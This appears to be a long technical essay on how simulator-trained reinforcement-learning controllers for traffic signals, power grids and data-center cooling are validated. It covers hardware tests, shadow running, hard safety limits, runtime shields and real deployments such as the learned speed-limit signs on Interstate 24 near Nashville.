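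The real situations have to be chosen at random. If a city tested its controller only on quiet days, the pairs would measure the simulator's error on those days, and the correction could be badly off for busy ones. Pairing also takes work, because engineers have to recreate each real situation in the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this for robots with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that builds a three-dimensional scene from camera images. For traffic, an engineer would need records of when each vehicle arrived and where it was going.

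### When the real trials contain no failures

Control variates work well for quantities that vary in every trial, such as delay, but poorly for rare failures. Suppose the controller fails in none of the 20 real hours and in none of their simulated copies, but fails in one in 10,000 simulated hours overall. Both $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar F_n$ are zero, so with $\beta = 1$ the combined estimate is one in 10,000, the same as the estimate from simulation alone.

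The usual formula for the error would give a narrow confidence interval here, because it relies on how much the differences between real and simulated results vary, and every difference is zero. That would make it look as if the real trials had confirmed the simulator, even though 20 hours without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% per hour. Statistical methods designed for small samples can avoid this false precision by giving a much wider interval.

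A high correlation for delay does not solve the problem either, because the simulator may predict delays very well but leave out whatever causes failures, such as a bus stuck across the intersection. The correlation needs to be between real and simulated failures, and nobody can estimate that without some real failures. Even if 20 clean trials were as informative as 105, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 3%. Surrogate safety measures such as near misses would provide more data, but their connection to crashes is uncertain.

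A more promising approach is to split the failure rate into two parts, as importance sampling does, and gather evidence separately on how often a dangerous condition occurs and how often the controller fails when it does. Suppose maintenance logs show that all the detectors on one road fail together in one hour out of 2,000. An engineer then creates this fault in 300 independent tests, and the controller handles all of them. By the rule of three, it fails in at most about 1% of such hours. The rate of failures from this cause is therefore below about one per 200,000 hours, if the logs are right and the tests are realistic. Showing the same thing by waiting for the fault to occur on its own would take 600,000 hours without such a failure, or 68 years at one intersection.

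The tests would be more convincing if the engineer ran them on the control equipment the city uses rather than in software alone. But they cover only this one fault, so the engineer would have to repeat them for every other dangerous situation on the list, and would still have no estimate for situations nobody had thought to include.

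## Hardware tests, shadow running and hard limits

In a hardware-in-the-loop test of an intersection, engineers connect a real signal controller of the kind cities use to a simulated road, so they don't have to simulate the controller. When a simulated car crosses a simulated detector, the simulator sends a call to the controller. The controller applies its own timing rules and changes its lights, and the simulator reads the lights and moves the cars accordingly.

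The device runs on its own clock, so simulating an hour of traffic takes an hour. Three hundred one-hour training episodes would take 12.5 days, so it makes sense to train a policy in software and save the hardware for later checks. Grid engineers test relays and controllers in a similar way. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) describes devices that exchange low-voltage signals with a simulated network running in real time, so engineers can stage faults without endangering a live grid.

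### What a signal cabinet does with a policy's requests

A learned policy usually runs on a separate computer and sends phase requests to the signal controller in the roadside cabinet. But manufacturers design these controllers mainly to run timing plans. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at Vanderbilt University that lets a program choose phases as traffic changes. The team connected SUMO to a commercial Econolite controller, which they set to show three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions between phases.

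The software took less than a millisecond on average to prepare a command, and in the example shown, the controller acknowledged it about seven milliseconds later. Changing the lights took much longer, about 5.2 seconds, and the software dropped any new command that arrived during a change. This wouldn't affect a policy that decides every ten seconds, but one that decides every second would lose about five decisions in a row. If that policy had trained in a simulator that accepted every request, it might have learned to rely on reversing changes partway through.

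The software also stops sending commands if the controller doesn't respond, if the lights don't match the command within ten seconds, or if the simulation repeatedly falls behind the clock. It then waits for a reset. The controller in these tests had no timing plan of its own, so on a street it would need one to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues don't report queues or travel times, so their tests show that the equipment can carry out a program's commands but not whether those commands are good for traffic.

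A hardware test can also show that the data a policy needs are unavailable. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (Stern, Levin and Kiani, 2024) tested max-pressure control on the types of signal controller that Hennepin County uses. Like most learned policies, this simple rule needs to know how many cars are waiting. One of the county's makes of video detector could not output queue lengths. Another was supposed to, but no real data were available, so the researchers converted SUMO's output into the format the manufacturer's developers had described. They conclude that max-pressure can run safely on this hardware. The tests support this conclusion for the program's commands, but the queue data came from SUMO throughout, and real cameras miss cars.

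In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed data from four radars at a working intersection to a signal-control program, which sent its recommendations to a commercial controller for 9.16 hours. The program is meant to work with a neural network that reconstructs faulty readings. The program produced a valid decision in all but 69 of 32,388 one-second cycles, and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The 69 failures would hardly matter if they were scattered, but if they were consecutive, the intersection went more than a minute without a new decision. Li and colleagues report a processing time of about 38 milliseconds, although 28 of those come from a separate test of the neural network. They don't report the effect on traffic.

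### A model road and a real car

In *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Vo and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated road as well. Their testbed, LibSignal++, is a 14-by-14-foot model road with small robot cars, cameras and real signal controllers. The camera readings contain real errors, which experimenters can measure because a positioning system records where each car actually was. Experimenters can also corrupt the sensor readings on purpose or change the road layout.

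*Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment*, a summary from Duckietown, which makes the robot platform, reports that the team ran three control policies repeatedly and measured throughput, waiting times and battery use. The results varied little enough for the team to call the testbed reproducible. But the policies followed hand-written rules, and the team left learned policies to later work, so the experiments don't show how well a simulator-trained policy transfers to the model road.

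Even if it ran learned policies, a scale model as small as LibSignal++ could not reproduce the long queues in which learned controllers lost the most time in simulation. The whole model is about as long as one real car. At a scale of 1 to 20, it would represent 85 meters of road, with room for about six cars in a lane on each side of an intersection.

Braking doesn't scale down by itself either. A real car traveling at 15 m/s needs 25 meters to stop if it brakes at 4.5 m/s². A 1:20 model would travel at 0.75 m/s and, braking at the same rate, stop in about six centimeters, equivalent to 1.25 meters at full size. To match the real car's stopping distance at scale, someone would have to program the model to brake 20 times more gently. Its driving behavior would then be an assumption, as in SUMO, and there would still be no human driver deciding whether to run a yellow light.

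Testing on a full-size vehicle avoids the problem of scale and can show which of a simulator's outputs to trust. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller that performs J-turns, in which a car drives backward, spins 180 degrees and continues forward. The controller succeeded in 90% of simulated trials under its training conditions, but only 17% of 1,152 new trials in the driving simulator CARLA met the acceptance criteria. The new trials used different weather, starting states and switching points between the phases of the turn. Part of the drop comes from the changed switching points, which are settings of the controller itself.

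They used the simulated results to choose a relatively safe speed, and then had a real Mini Cooper perform two J-turns in a parking lot:

| | Real car, two runs | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179° and 171° | 182° |
| Peak yaw rate (speed of rotation) | 40 and 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll (sideways lean) | 2.6° and 1.9° | 0.25° |

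Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that three measures match reality: heading change, yaw rate adjusted for speed, and sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Cornering force and roll do not match. The evidence for this mismatch is convincing because the two errors go in opposite directions. The simulated car cornered at least 3.5 times as hard as the real one but leaned only about a tenth as much, although harder cornering should make a car lean more. The real car's lower speed could explain its weaker cornering force but not its greater lean. The likely cause is that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

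The evidence for the matches is weaker, because there were only two real runs and their peak yaw rates differed by a factor of three. The researchers also calculated the real car's sideslip from its heading, assuming that its direction of travel stayed nearly constant. Under that assumption, any car that turns through 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of 90 degrees, so the close agreement in peak sideslip (88 and 85 degrees) adds little evidence beyond the agreement in heading.

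The simulator may therefore predict well enough whether the car will complete the turn, but it predicts rollovers poorly. Traffic simulators also need to be checked separately for each measure.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the policy receives live data from the road while the existing controller runs the intersection, and a computer records what the policy would have done. The learned speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 in Tennessee went through a shadow phase before entering service.

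Shadow running is a good way to find broken detectors, unexpected data formats, slow computers and requests for forbidden phases. It can also test a program that interprets detector readings. Li and colleagues took an hour of readings from twelve detector channels at a real intersection, hid half of them and had their neural network reconstruct the rest, so they could compare its output with the hidden readings. The comparison was fair because the network could not affect the readings.

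A signal decision is harder to judge because it changes the traffic that comes next. Suppose 12 cars arrive on a road in every 90-second cycle. The existing controller gives them 30 seconds of green, which is just enough. The policy would give them 25 seconds, enough for only ten cars. In shadow running, the existing controller clears the road in every cycle, so the log records only a five-second difference. If the policy were in control and kept giving 25 seconds, two more cars would be left over in each cycle, and 60 would be waiting after 45 minutes. The policy might lengthen the green as the queue grew, but shadow running can't test this, however long it lasts, because the existing controller keeps clearing the road.

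Shadow running can also give a policy unrealistic inputs. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes LemgoRL, a simulator for training a policy to run one intersection in the German town of Lemgo. The policy decides every second, and its inputs include the current phase and how long it has been requesting another one. In shadow running, its requests would have no effect. If the existing controller kept a green light for 40 seconds after the policy first requested a change, the policy might repeat the request every second. The log would then record one decision as 40 disagreements, and the time spent requesting a phase could rise to values that never occurred in training. As a result, the policy's recorded decisions might differ from those it would make if it were in control.

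Engineers can partly fill this gap by starting a simulation from a recorded moment and letting the policy control it for a few minutes. This brings back the simulator's errors, but they have less time to build up than in a simulation of the whole rush hour.

### Limits that work whatever the policy does

Hard limits are fixed rules outside the policy that block or replace forbidden actions. Traffic signal cabinets had them long before anyone tried learned controllers. The signal controller keeps each green light on for a minimum time and inserts the yellow and all-red intervals, whichever phase comes next. A separate device, the conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, checks the voltages on the lamp circuits. If conflicting movements have a green at the same time, it overrides the controller and makes the signals flash, typically red.

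The conflict monitor doesn't need a model of traffic, and it works whether the fault is in the policy, the software that passes on its requests or the controller. Zhang and colleagues added a similar check in software to the Vanderbilt testbed, where the program consults a table of phase pairs before it sends a command. They write that a 1 in the table marks a conflict, but in the printed table the ones mark the eight pairs that can safely run together. The mistake is probably only in the paper, because the controller ran compatible pairs without trouble. The same mistake in a program would block every safe pair and let conflicting pairs through, and the other safeguards in the cabinet would have to stop the conflicting pairs.

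A separate monitor also makes it possible to support claims about very rare failures. Suppose a faulty policy and its software would cause conflicting greens once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to react once in 10,000 times. If the two fail independently, conflicting greens would persist once in 10 million hours. That rate is too low to confirm by waiting for failures at an intersection, but a technician can test the monitor thousands of times by applying conflicting voltages. Independence is also more plausible here than between two policies trained in the same simulator, because the monitor is a separate device that wasn't trained in the simulator.

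LemgoRL includes a more elaborate set of limits, called the traffic signal logic unit. Traffic engineers built it with LISA, a commercial program for designing real signal controls. The unit can override the policy's choice of phase. If pedestrians have not yet had their minimum green time, for example, it keeps the current phase. It also inserts an all-red phase where a change requires one, and allows a priority green for left turns only after one particular phase. Müller and colleagues designed the unit for both the simulator and the street, so the policy trains under the restrictions it will later face. This avoids the kind of mismatch that simulated phase restrictions caused in the CityFlow and SUMO experiments.

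Some limits are meant to help drivers. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) notes that drivers may be confused if a controller can choose phases in any order. In *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a talk on the Lemgo project, Müller (2024) explains that some phase changes reduce travel time but are undesirable for reasons like this, which are hard to express in a reward. The team removed those changes from the policy's options.

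A policy can obey all these rules and still control traffic badly. In LemgoRL, Müller and colleagues tested a policy that ran through the phases in a fixed order but chose their lengths at random. Vehicles waited 167 seconds on average and pedestrians 125 seconds, compared with 38 and 2 seconds under the learned policy. The table shows which failures the usual limits prevent:

| Failure | What prevents it |
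|---|---|
| Lasting conflicting greens | Conflict monitor |
| Too little time for pedestrians to cross | Minimum green and clearance times |
| Green changes straight to red | Yellow interval in the signal controller |
| One road waits for many minutes | A maximum waiting time, if engineers set one |
| Queue backs up onto a highway | A detector on the ramp and a special rule, if engineers add them |
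| Gridlock across several intersections | No standard limit in a single cabinet |

The failures in the last three rows can result from a series of decisions that are each allowed. Suppose a highway exit ramp has room for 40 cars, and eight arrive in each 90-second cycle. The policy gives the ramp ten seconds of green. This exceeds the minimum green time, but only five cars get through. The queue grows by three cars per cycle and reaches the highway after about 20 minutes. Fast traffic then meets stationary cars, even though the signals never showed a forbidden combination.

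An engineer could add a rule that gives the ramp a longer green whenever a detector near the highway senses a queue. But the extra green time has to come from another road, where a queue may then block an intersection. Simulation can show how the policy and the rule work together over a whole rush hour.

### Shields that predict what an action will do

In a power grid, it's often impossible to list the dangerous actions in advance. Disconnecting a line may be harmless at night but cause a blackout in the afternoon. A runtime shield therefore simulates each action before the controller carries it out.

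*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests such a shield in Grid2Op. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the shield predicts the load on every line one step later. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing. In the main stress test, a line on the 14-substation grid went out of service, and each controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. These are averages over 20 episodes:

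| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but it did not keep the lines within their limits, even though the paper describes safety as guaranteed at runtime. Blocking actions that would cause an overload does not remove one that the outage has already caused. Doing nothing may leave the line overloaded, and the only kind of alternative the appendix lists is disconnecting another line.

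The two-level policy, in which a high-level policy chooses from a small set of actions and a lower level checks them, did much better. However, the shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The stress test can't confirm this because it didn't include the two-level policy without a shield. Twenty episodes without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

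On a larger grid with 59 lines, every controller lasted all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield. The shield had no collapses to prevent, so the test shows little about its value on large grids. At five minutes per step, 200 steps is less than 17 hours, while the episodes in RL2Grid last a month.

These results also depend on the shield having an accurate model. Grid2Op simulated the grid and also supplied the shield's predictions. The paper acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute or cautious approximations. Suppose the shield predicts that an action will load a line to 95% of its limit, but the line actually carries 8% more power than predicted. The shield allows the action, and the line reaches about 103%. Lowering the threshold to 90% would prevent this, but it would also block many harmless actions, some of which might have relieved an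 overload elsewhere. No threshold on line loads would reliably catch a dangerous rise in voltage like the one that preceded the Iberian blackout.

Errors in the shield's model are especially dangerous if the policy trained in the same simulator, because the shield will underestimate the same risks that the policy learned to take. Engineers could give the shield a different model, though both models might leave out the same things. The shield could also rely on measurements, as a conflict monitor does. Protective relays on power lines work this way, but they react only after something has gone wrong, and disconnecting an overloaded line can start the cascade that the shield is meant to prevent.

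## What happened when simulator-trained controllers went into service

On March 8, 2024, a policy trained in a traffic simulator began controlling the speed-limit signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The highway carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has one of the highest crash rates in the state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe how they built and tested the system. The deployment is an unusually good test of simulated evidence because they published forecasts as well as results, and others have since evaluated the same road.

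The 67 signs are about half a mile apart, and each can change its speed limit every 30 seconds. When a queue forms, the signs before it show 60, 50, 40 and then 30 mph, so that drivers slow down before they reach stopped traffic. The signs are mainly meant to prevent rear-end crashes.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

Each sign is a separate agent, but all of them use the same neural network. For each sign, the network receives the speed and density of traffic at the sign's own radar sensor and at the next one upstream, along with the limit selected for the next sign downstream. It selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign in turn, starting with the one farthest downstream. The reward penalizes high limits in congested traffic and favors a smooth step-down toward a queue and high limits when the road is clear.

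Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on seven miles of I-24, simulated in TransModeler. Heavy traffic for one hour created a queue where a ramp joined the highway, and lighter traffic in the next hour let it clear. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind. They then tested the policy, without further training, on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and various rates of compliance.

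*MARVEL*, the team's simulation study, reports in its 2023 abstract that the policy improved safety by 63.4% compared with no control, and mobility by 58.6% compared with an algorithm already used on I-24. A summary of an earlier study by the same team, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), gives a more modest forecast, in which a safety measure improved by 31% to 33% but delay rose by 5% to 6.5%.

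Shadow running came next, starting on January 1, 2024. The policy received live radar data while an older, rule-based algorithm set the speed limits. The main weakness of shadow running is that the controller's decisions don't affect the traffic. This matters less for speed limits than for traffic lights, because a speed limit that few drivers obey changes the traffic only a little.

### How often the safety guards stepped in

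Federal rules let the limit drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The program enforces this before the policy chooses, by masking the forbidden options. If the next sign downstream will show 40, the program removes 60 and 70 from the list. Three guards then check the policy's choice:

- Limits have to stay close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded road where cars are moving at 33 mph, the guard posts 40. If it picks 30 where they are moving at 44, the guard posts up to 50.
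- No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- No single sign may show a higher limit than both of its neighbors. If three signs in a row read 30, 60 and 50, the guard changes the 60 to 50.

In the first six months, the system made about 34 million decisions. The guards changed these shares of them:

| | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 18.7% | 12.6% |
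| All signs, peak hours | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Signs with the standard 70 mph maximum, whole day | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Signs with the standard 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 7.0% | 13.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the policy runs "up to 98%" of the time without intervention, but that figure is for the standard signs over the whole day. Six signs in each direction have a lower legal maximum, and the policy was trained as if all signs were the same. When the road is clear, it selects 70 at those signs too, so the guard makes frequent but harmless corrections to lower the limit.

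The peak-hour figures are more informative, because even a program that always asked for 70 would need little correction in light night-time traffic. At peak hours, the guards changed about one decision in 14 westbound and one in seven eastbound, even on the standard signs. Masking an option doesn't count as an intervention, so the figures leave out how often the policy would have chosen a forbidden step without the mask.

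### Whether the policy warned drivers in time

The real sensor readings differed from the simulated ones. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the mismatch as a heat map of Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift that would make one set of readings match the other. If half the simulated speeds were 30 mph and half 60, while half the real ones were 40 and half 60, the distance would be 5 mph.

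Finding a mismatch of this kind doesn't establish how much harm it does. The policy may have worked fairly well despite it, because its task is simple and it gets new readings every 30 seconds. If traffic ahead is moving at 25 mph, drivers need a low limit whether or not the simulator predicted the queue correctly.

A better test is whether the signs warned drivers. Zhang and colleagues studied a 4.2-mile section where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They used the recorded speeds from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to calculate the traffic speeds a driver would have met on each trip. If the driver would have slowed below 30 mph before the next sign, they judged that the last sign passed should have shown 30. They counted a warning as false if the sign showed 30 but traffic never slowed to 40 mph or less.

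| Controller | Controller's data | Data used to judge it | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, separate lanes | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned controller appeared to miss only 2% of slowdowns when checked against its own radar data, but cameras showed that it missed 11.4%. The radar data are averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes, so a brief wave of slow traffic can disappear from them. The controller then can't detect the wave, and neither can anyone who checks its performance with the same data. Scoring a policy in the simulator where it trained creates a similar problem. Part of the difference between the two miss rates may also come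 from the approximate method used to calculate the radar-based figures.

The comparison with the older rules is the best evidence that the learned policy improved something. Both controllers had the same radar data, and both were scored against the camera data. The learned policy missed fewer than half as many slowdowns as the older rules, with about the same rate of false warnings, so it didn't do better merely by showing 30 more often. The older rules ran only in shadow during this test, without controlling the signs, but that probably made little difference because so few drivers were expected to obey them.

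The learned policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash, taking less than a minute on average while the older rules took 2.15 minutes. Reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic management center's database, and some of the center's staff began using the signs to find crashes.

Better data would also have helped. Giving the learned policy camera data, with no new training, raised its success rate from 88.6% to 94.0%. That gain is more than a third as large as the gain from replacing the old rules with the learned policy.

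### What happened to crashes

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%. The results table shows something less clear. It compares the year before the signs went live on June 20, 2023 with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the signs showed, or would have shown, a lowered limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
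| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier crash) | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the 14% fall plus the 12% rise in crashes at other times. This treats crashes at other times as a control group and assumes that the rest would have risen too without the signs. That is reasonable, since traffic grew by 6.6%, but it depends on sorting the crashes the same way in both years.

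There were no signs in the first year, so Zhang and colleagues ran the control algorithm on old radar data to work out when signs would have shown a lower limit. If this method put just 2.6 crashes a month in the wrong category, it would account for the whole 14% fall and most of the 12% rise. The total barely changed, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a real benefit offset by heavier traffic. The fall could also be luck, since it amounts to about 31 crashes in a year, roughly one and a half times the variation expected by chance.

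Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence of the learned policy's effect, because that policy was in use for only 104 of the 366 days after the signs went live. Zhang and colleagues state that they combined the learned and rule-based periods to get a larger sample. The title of a federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), however, credits the AI system with the 14% reduction.

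A later report separates the periods. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) compares crashes in each phase with the average for the same dates in two earlier years:

| Phase | Expected from earlier years | Actual | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs on, before the AI software (June–September 2023) | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
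| AI software with hand-written rules (September 2023–February 2024) | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
| Learned policy (March–December 2024) | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

The largest fall in crashes came before the AI software was running, so the drop of about 15% between the last two rows doesn't show that the learned policy prevented crashes. Something other than the choice of algorithm evidently changes the crash count by just as much, perhaps the season, roadworks or drivers' first reaction to the new signs. Under the learned policy, crashes with serious injuries rose from 27 to 30 and fatal ones fell from nine to eight, but both changes are well within what chance could produce.

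Gu and Han (2025), *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, has the strongest design. They used nearby stretches of I-40 and I-65 to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. They predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes in the two years after the signs went live, and 1,130 occurred, 14% fewer than predicted. Crashes with minor injuries were 10% below the prediction. They also report an 18% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a 16% increase, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.

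Gu and Han's results suggest that the signs prevented some crashes, but they don't separate the effects of the different algorithms. Gu and Han also write that the AI system was deployed only in late summer 2025, which contradicts the other reports. A benefit of this size is not unusual for variable speed limits. Gu and Han cite earlier evaluations that found 9% to 32% fewer injury crashes, and most such systems use hand-written rules. In Virginia, a 15-mile system on I-95 reduced the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22% and of rear-end crashes by 9%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). Most of the benefit may therefore come from the signs themselves rather than from the program that controls them.

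The halving of secondary crashes didn't last in Gu and Han's data. They counted 97 in the year before the signs, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second, which was the first full year under the learned policy.

All these counts also miss many crashes. Over about five months, the traffic center recorded only 56% of the crashes that cameras on I-24 detected, and the police database included 45%. The center recorded a larger share after the system went live, so counts based on its records, including those in the 2025 paper, may understate the benefit.

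An experiment could settle whether the learned policy prevents more crashes than the older rules. The state has both programs and could switch between them in randomly chosen weeks. With about 150 recorded crashes a month, reliably detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 20 months. The Tennessee Department of Transportation didn't want to switch the system off for a comparison because drivers would have lost its benefits. Alternating two working algorithms would have avoided most of that objection.

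### Forecasts and results on I-24

The traffic did not speed up. Gu and Han found that the average westbound trip at peak hours took 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 in the first year after and 31.4 in the second. Congestion also started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted longer. Much of this may be due to growth in traffic, and westbound trips had already lengthened by 3.6 minutes in the year before the signs. Here is how the forecasts compare with what happened:

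| | Simulated forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, compared with no control | 31% to 63% better | Rear-end crashes 14% below prediction, under all algorithms combined |
| Delay, compared with no control | 5% to 6.5% more | Peak delay per mile up 9% eastbound and 41% westbound, with more traffic |
| Mobility, compared with the older algorithm | 58.6% better | No controlled comparison |
| Successful warnings | None in the published summaries | 88.6%, compared with 74.4% for the older rules |

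The safety forecast and the crash results are in different units. A simulator can measure how smoothly vehicles slow down, but a 63% improvement in such a measure doesn't imply 63% fewer crashes. The forecast was probably right that the signs would help, but it couldn't show how much they would help.

The forecast of better mobility has even less support. The state's travel times for each phase are the closest thing to a test. Under the hand-written rules, westbound trips took 2% longer than in earlier years and eastbound trips less than 1% longer. Under the learned policy, westbound trips took 7% longer than in earlier years and eastbound trips 3% longer. Traffic was growing, so these figures don't show that the learned policy slowed drivers down, but they also show no sign of the large improvement that the simulation predicted.

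One reason may be that the deployed system is not allowed to set the speed limits that would help most. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a traffic model to estimate that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on a 5.6-kilometer stretch of I-24 over eight congested days. Such limits slow traffic before it reaches a jam, so they sometimes need to be well below the current speed. The deployed system has a guard that prevents this by keeping limits close to actual speeds. Zhang and colleagues accept this restriction because the traffic center wanted limits it could easily explain to drivers. The 58.5% figure is also simulated, so it calls for the same caution as the other forecasts.

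Estimates of the project's value differ widely too. The state calculated a return of $4.98 for every dollar spent on the whole corridor, including the signs and sensors, while Gu and Han calculated $1.13. About 44% of the state's estimated crash savings came from preventing one death a year, valued at $13.2 million. Gu and Han left deaths out because, with only eight or nine a year on the road, a difference of one could easily be chance.

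### Beijing's AI-run traffic signals

The I-24 deployment shows that a policy trained in a simulator can run highway signs for years. Traffic lights are a harder case, because a bad decision directly blocks a road. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a signal controller trained with reinforcement learning (RL). By 2026, AI software was running public traffic lights, but it isn't clear from the best-known examples that it uses RL.

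In June 2026, Beijing Daily, the city's official newspaper, reported on AI traffic lights at 19 intersections in Haidian district (*北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%*, 2026). It said that cameras feed a digital copy of the streets, and a large AI model analyzes the queues and produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. The system can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of the intersections, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

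A different system runs 62 intersections in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five cooperating programs that coordinate, diagnose, optimize, control and evaluate. They use data from navigation apps and roadside video, and complete a round of checks every 15 to 20 minutes. Delay fell by more than 15% on average at the main intersections, and stops on main roads fell by 25.2%. On one road, drivers making a round trip through 58 signals outside peak hours now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19.

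Neither article mentions reinforcement learning or training in a simulator. The Haidian system may test its timing plans on the digital copy before choosing one, but that would be searching through simulated outcomes rather than running a learned policy. The Chaoyang system's "green wave", in which successive lights turn green as a group of cars arrives, is a long-established technique that does not require a learned controller.

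The articles report no control group or simulated forecast, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI. The Haidian article compares the new system with lights that keep the same timing all day, a weak baseline that hand-updated timings might also have beaten. In Chaoyang, the rollout ran from June to August, when school holidays reduce traffic. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

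### Grid voltage in Jiangsu

Power companies have also brought learned controllers into their control rooms. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype at the State Grid company in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. Every five minutes, the prototype exchanges data with the operators' main software and proposes settings that keep voltages in range and reduce the power lost in the lines. The team trained it offline and retrains it periodically.

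The evaluation used real snapshots of the grid and calculated what the voltages and losses would be after each proposed action. The reported benefit is therefore also simulated, even though the software was connected to a working control center. It is more trustworthy than a result from a simulated month in Grid2Op, because each calculation starts from the grid's measured state and looks only one step ahead, so errors do not accumulate. It still depends on correct equipment data, which the security checks before the Iberian blackout lacked.

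### Cooling data centers without a simulator

Some controllers learn from records of the system they will run instead of a simulator. This method, called offline reinforcement learning, uses a log of past states, the actions the old controller took, and what happened next.

The main difficulty is that the program can't try anything out. Suppose a data center has always run its cooling fans at between 60% and 80% of full speed. A neural network trained on the log might wrongly estimate that 30% would save a great deal of energy without overheating the servers, and the log contains nothing to correct the mistake. Offline methods therefore penalize actions far from the recorded ones, so the resulting policy might choose 55% but not 30%.

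Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They built some physics into the network so that it could learn more from limited data, then let the policy control cooling units in a working data center. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21% and never violated a safety or operating limit. In an earlier project, DeepMind and Google measured savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

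These savings were measured on real equipment, so they don't depend on a simulator's assumptions, and there was no simulated forecast to compare them with. The safety record is more limited. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with a rate as high as about one violation every 670 hours. That may be acceptable for cooling, where temperatures rise slowly and an operator can usually step in before damage occurs.

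Learning from logs would be harder for traffic lights, because an intersection may have followed the same timing plan for years. A city could vary the timings slightly to collect better data, but an offline policy would still have to stay close to the timings the city had tried. Learning from logs therefore suits gradual improvements to a system that already works. A simulator lets a policy explore very different strategies, but some of them may work only in the simulator.

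## What regulators and standards ask of simulated evidence

Simulated results help a supplier only if whoever approves the controller accepts them as evidence. Two engineering standards, one from spaceflight and one from medicine, set out how to decide whether to accept them. The method can easily be applied to traffic signals and power grids, though neither standard was written for them.

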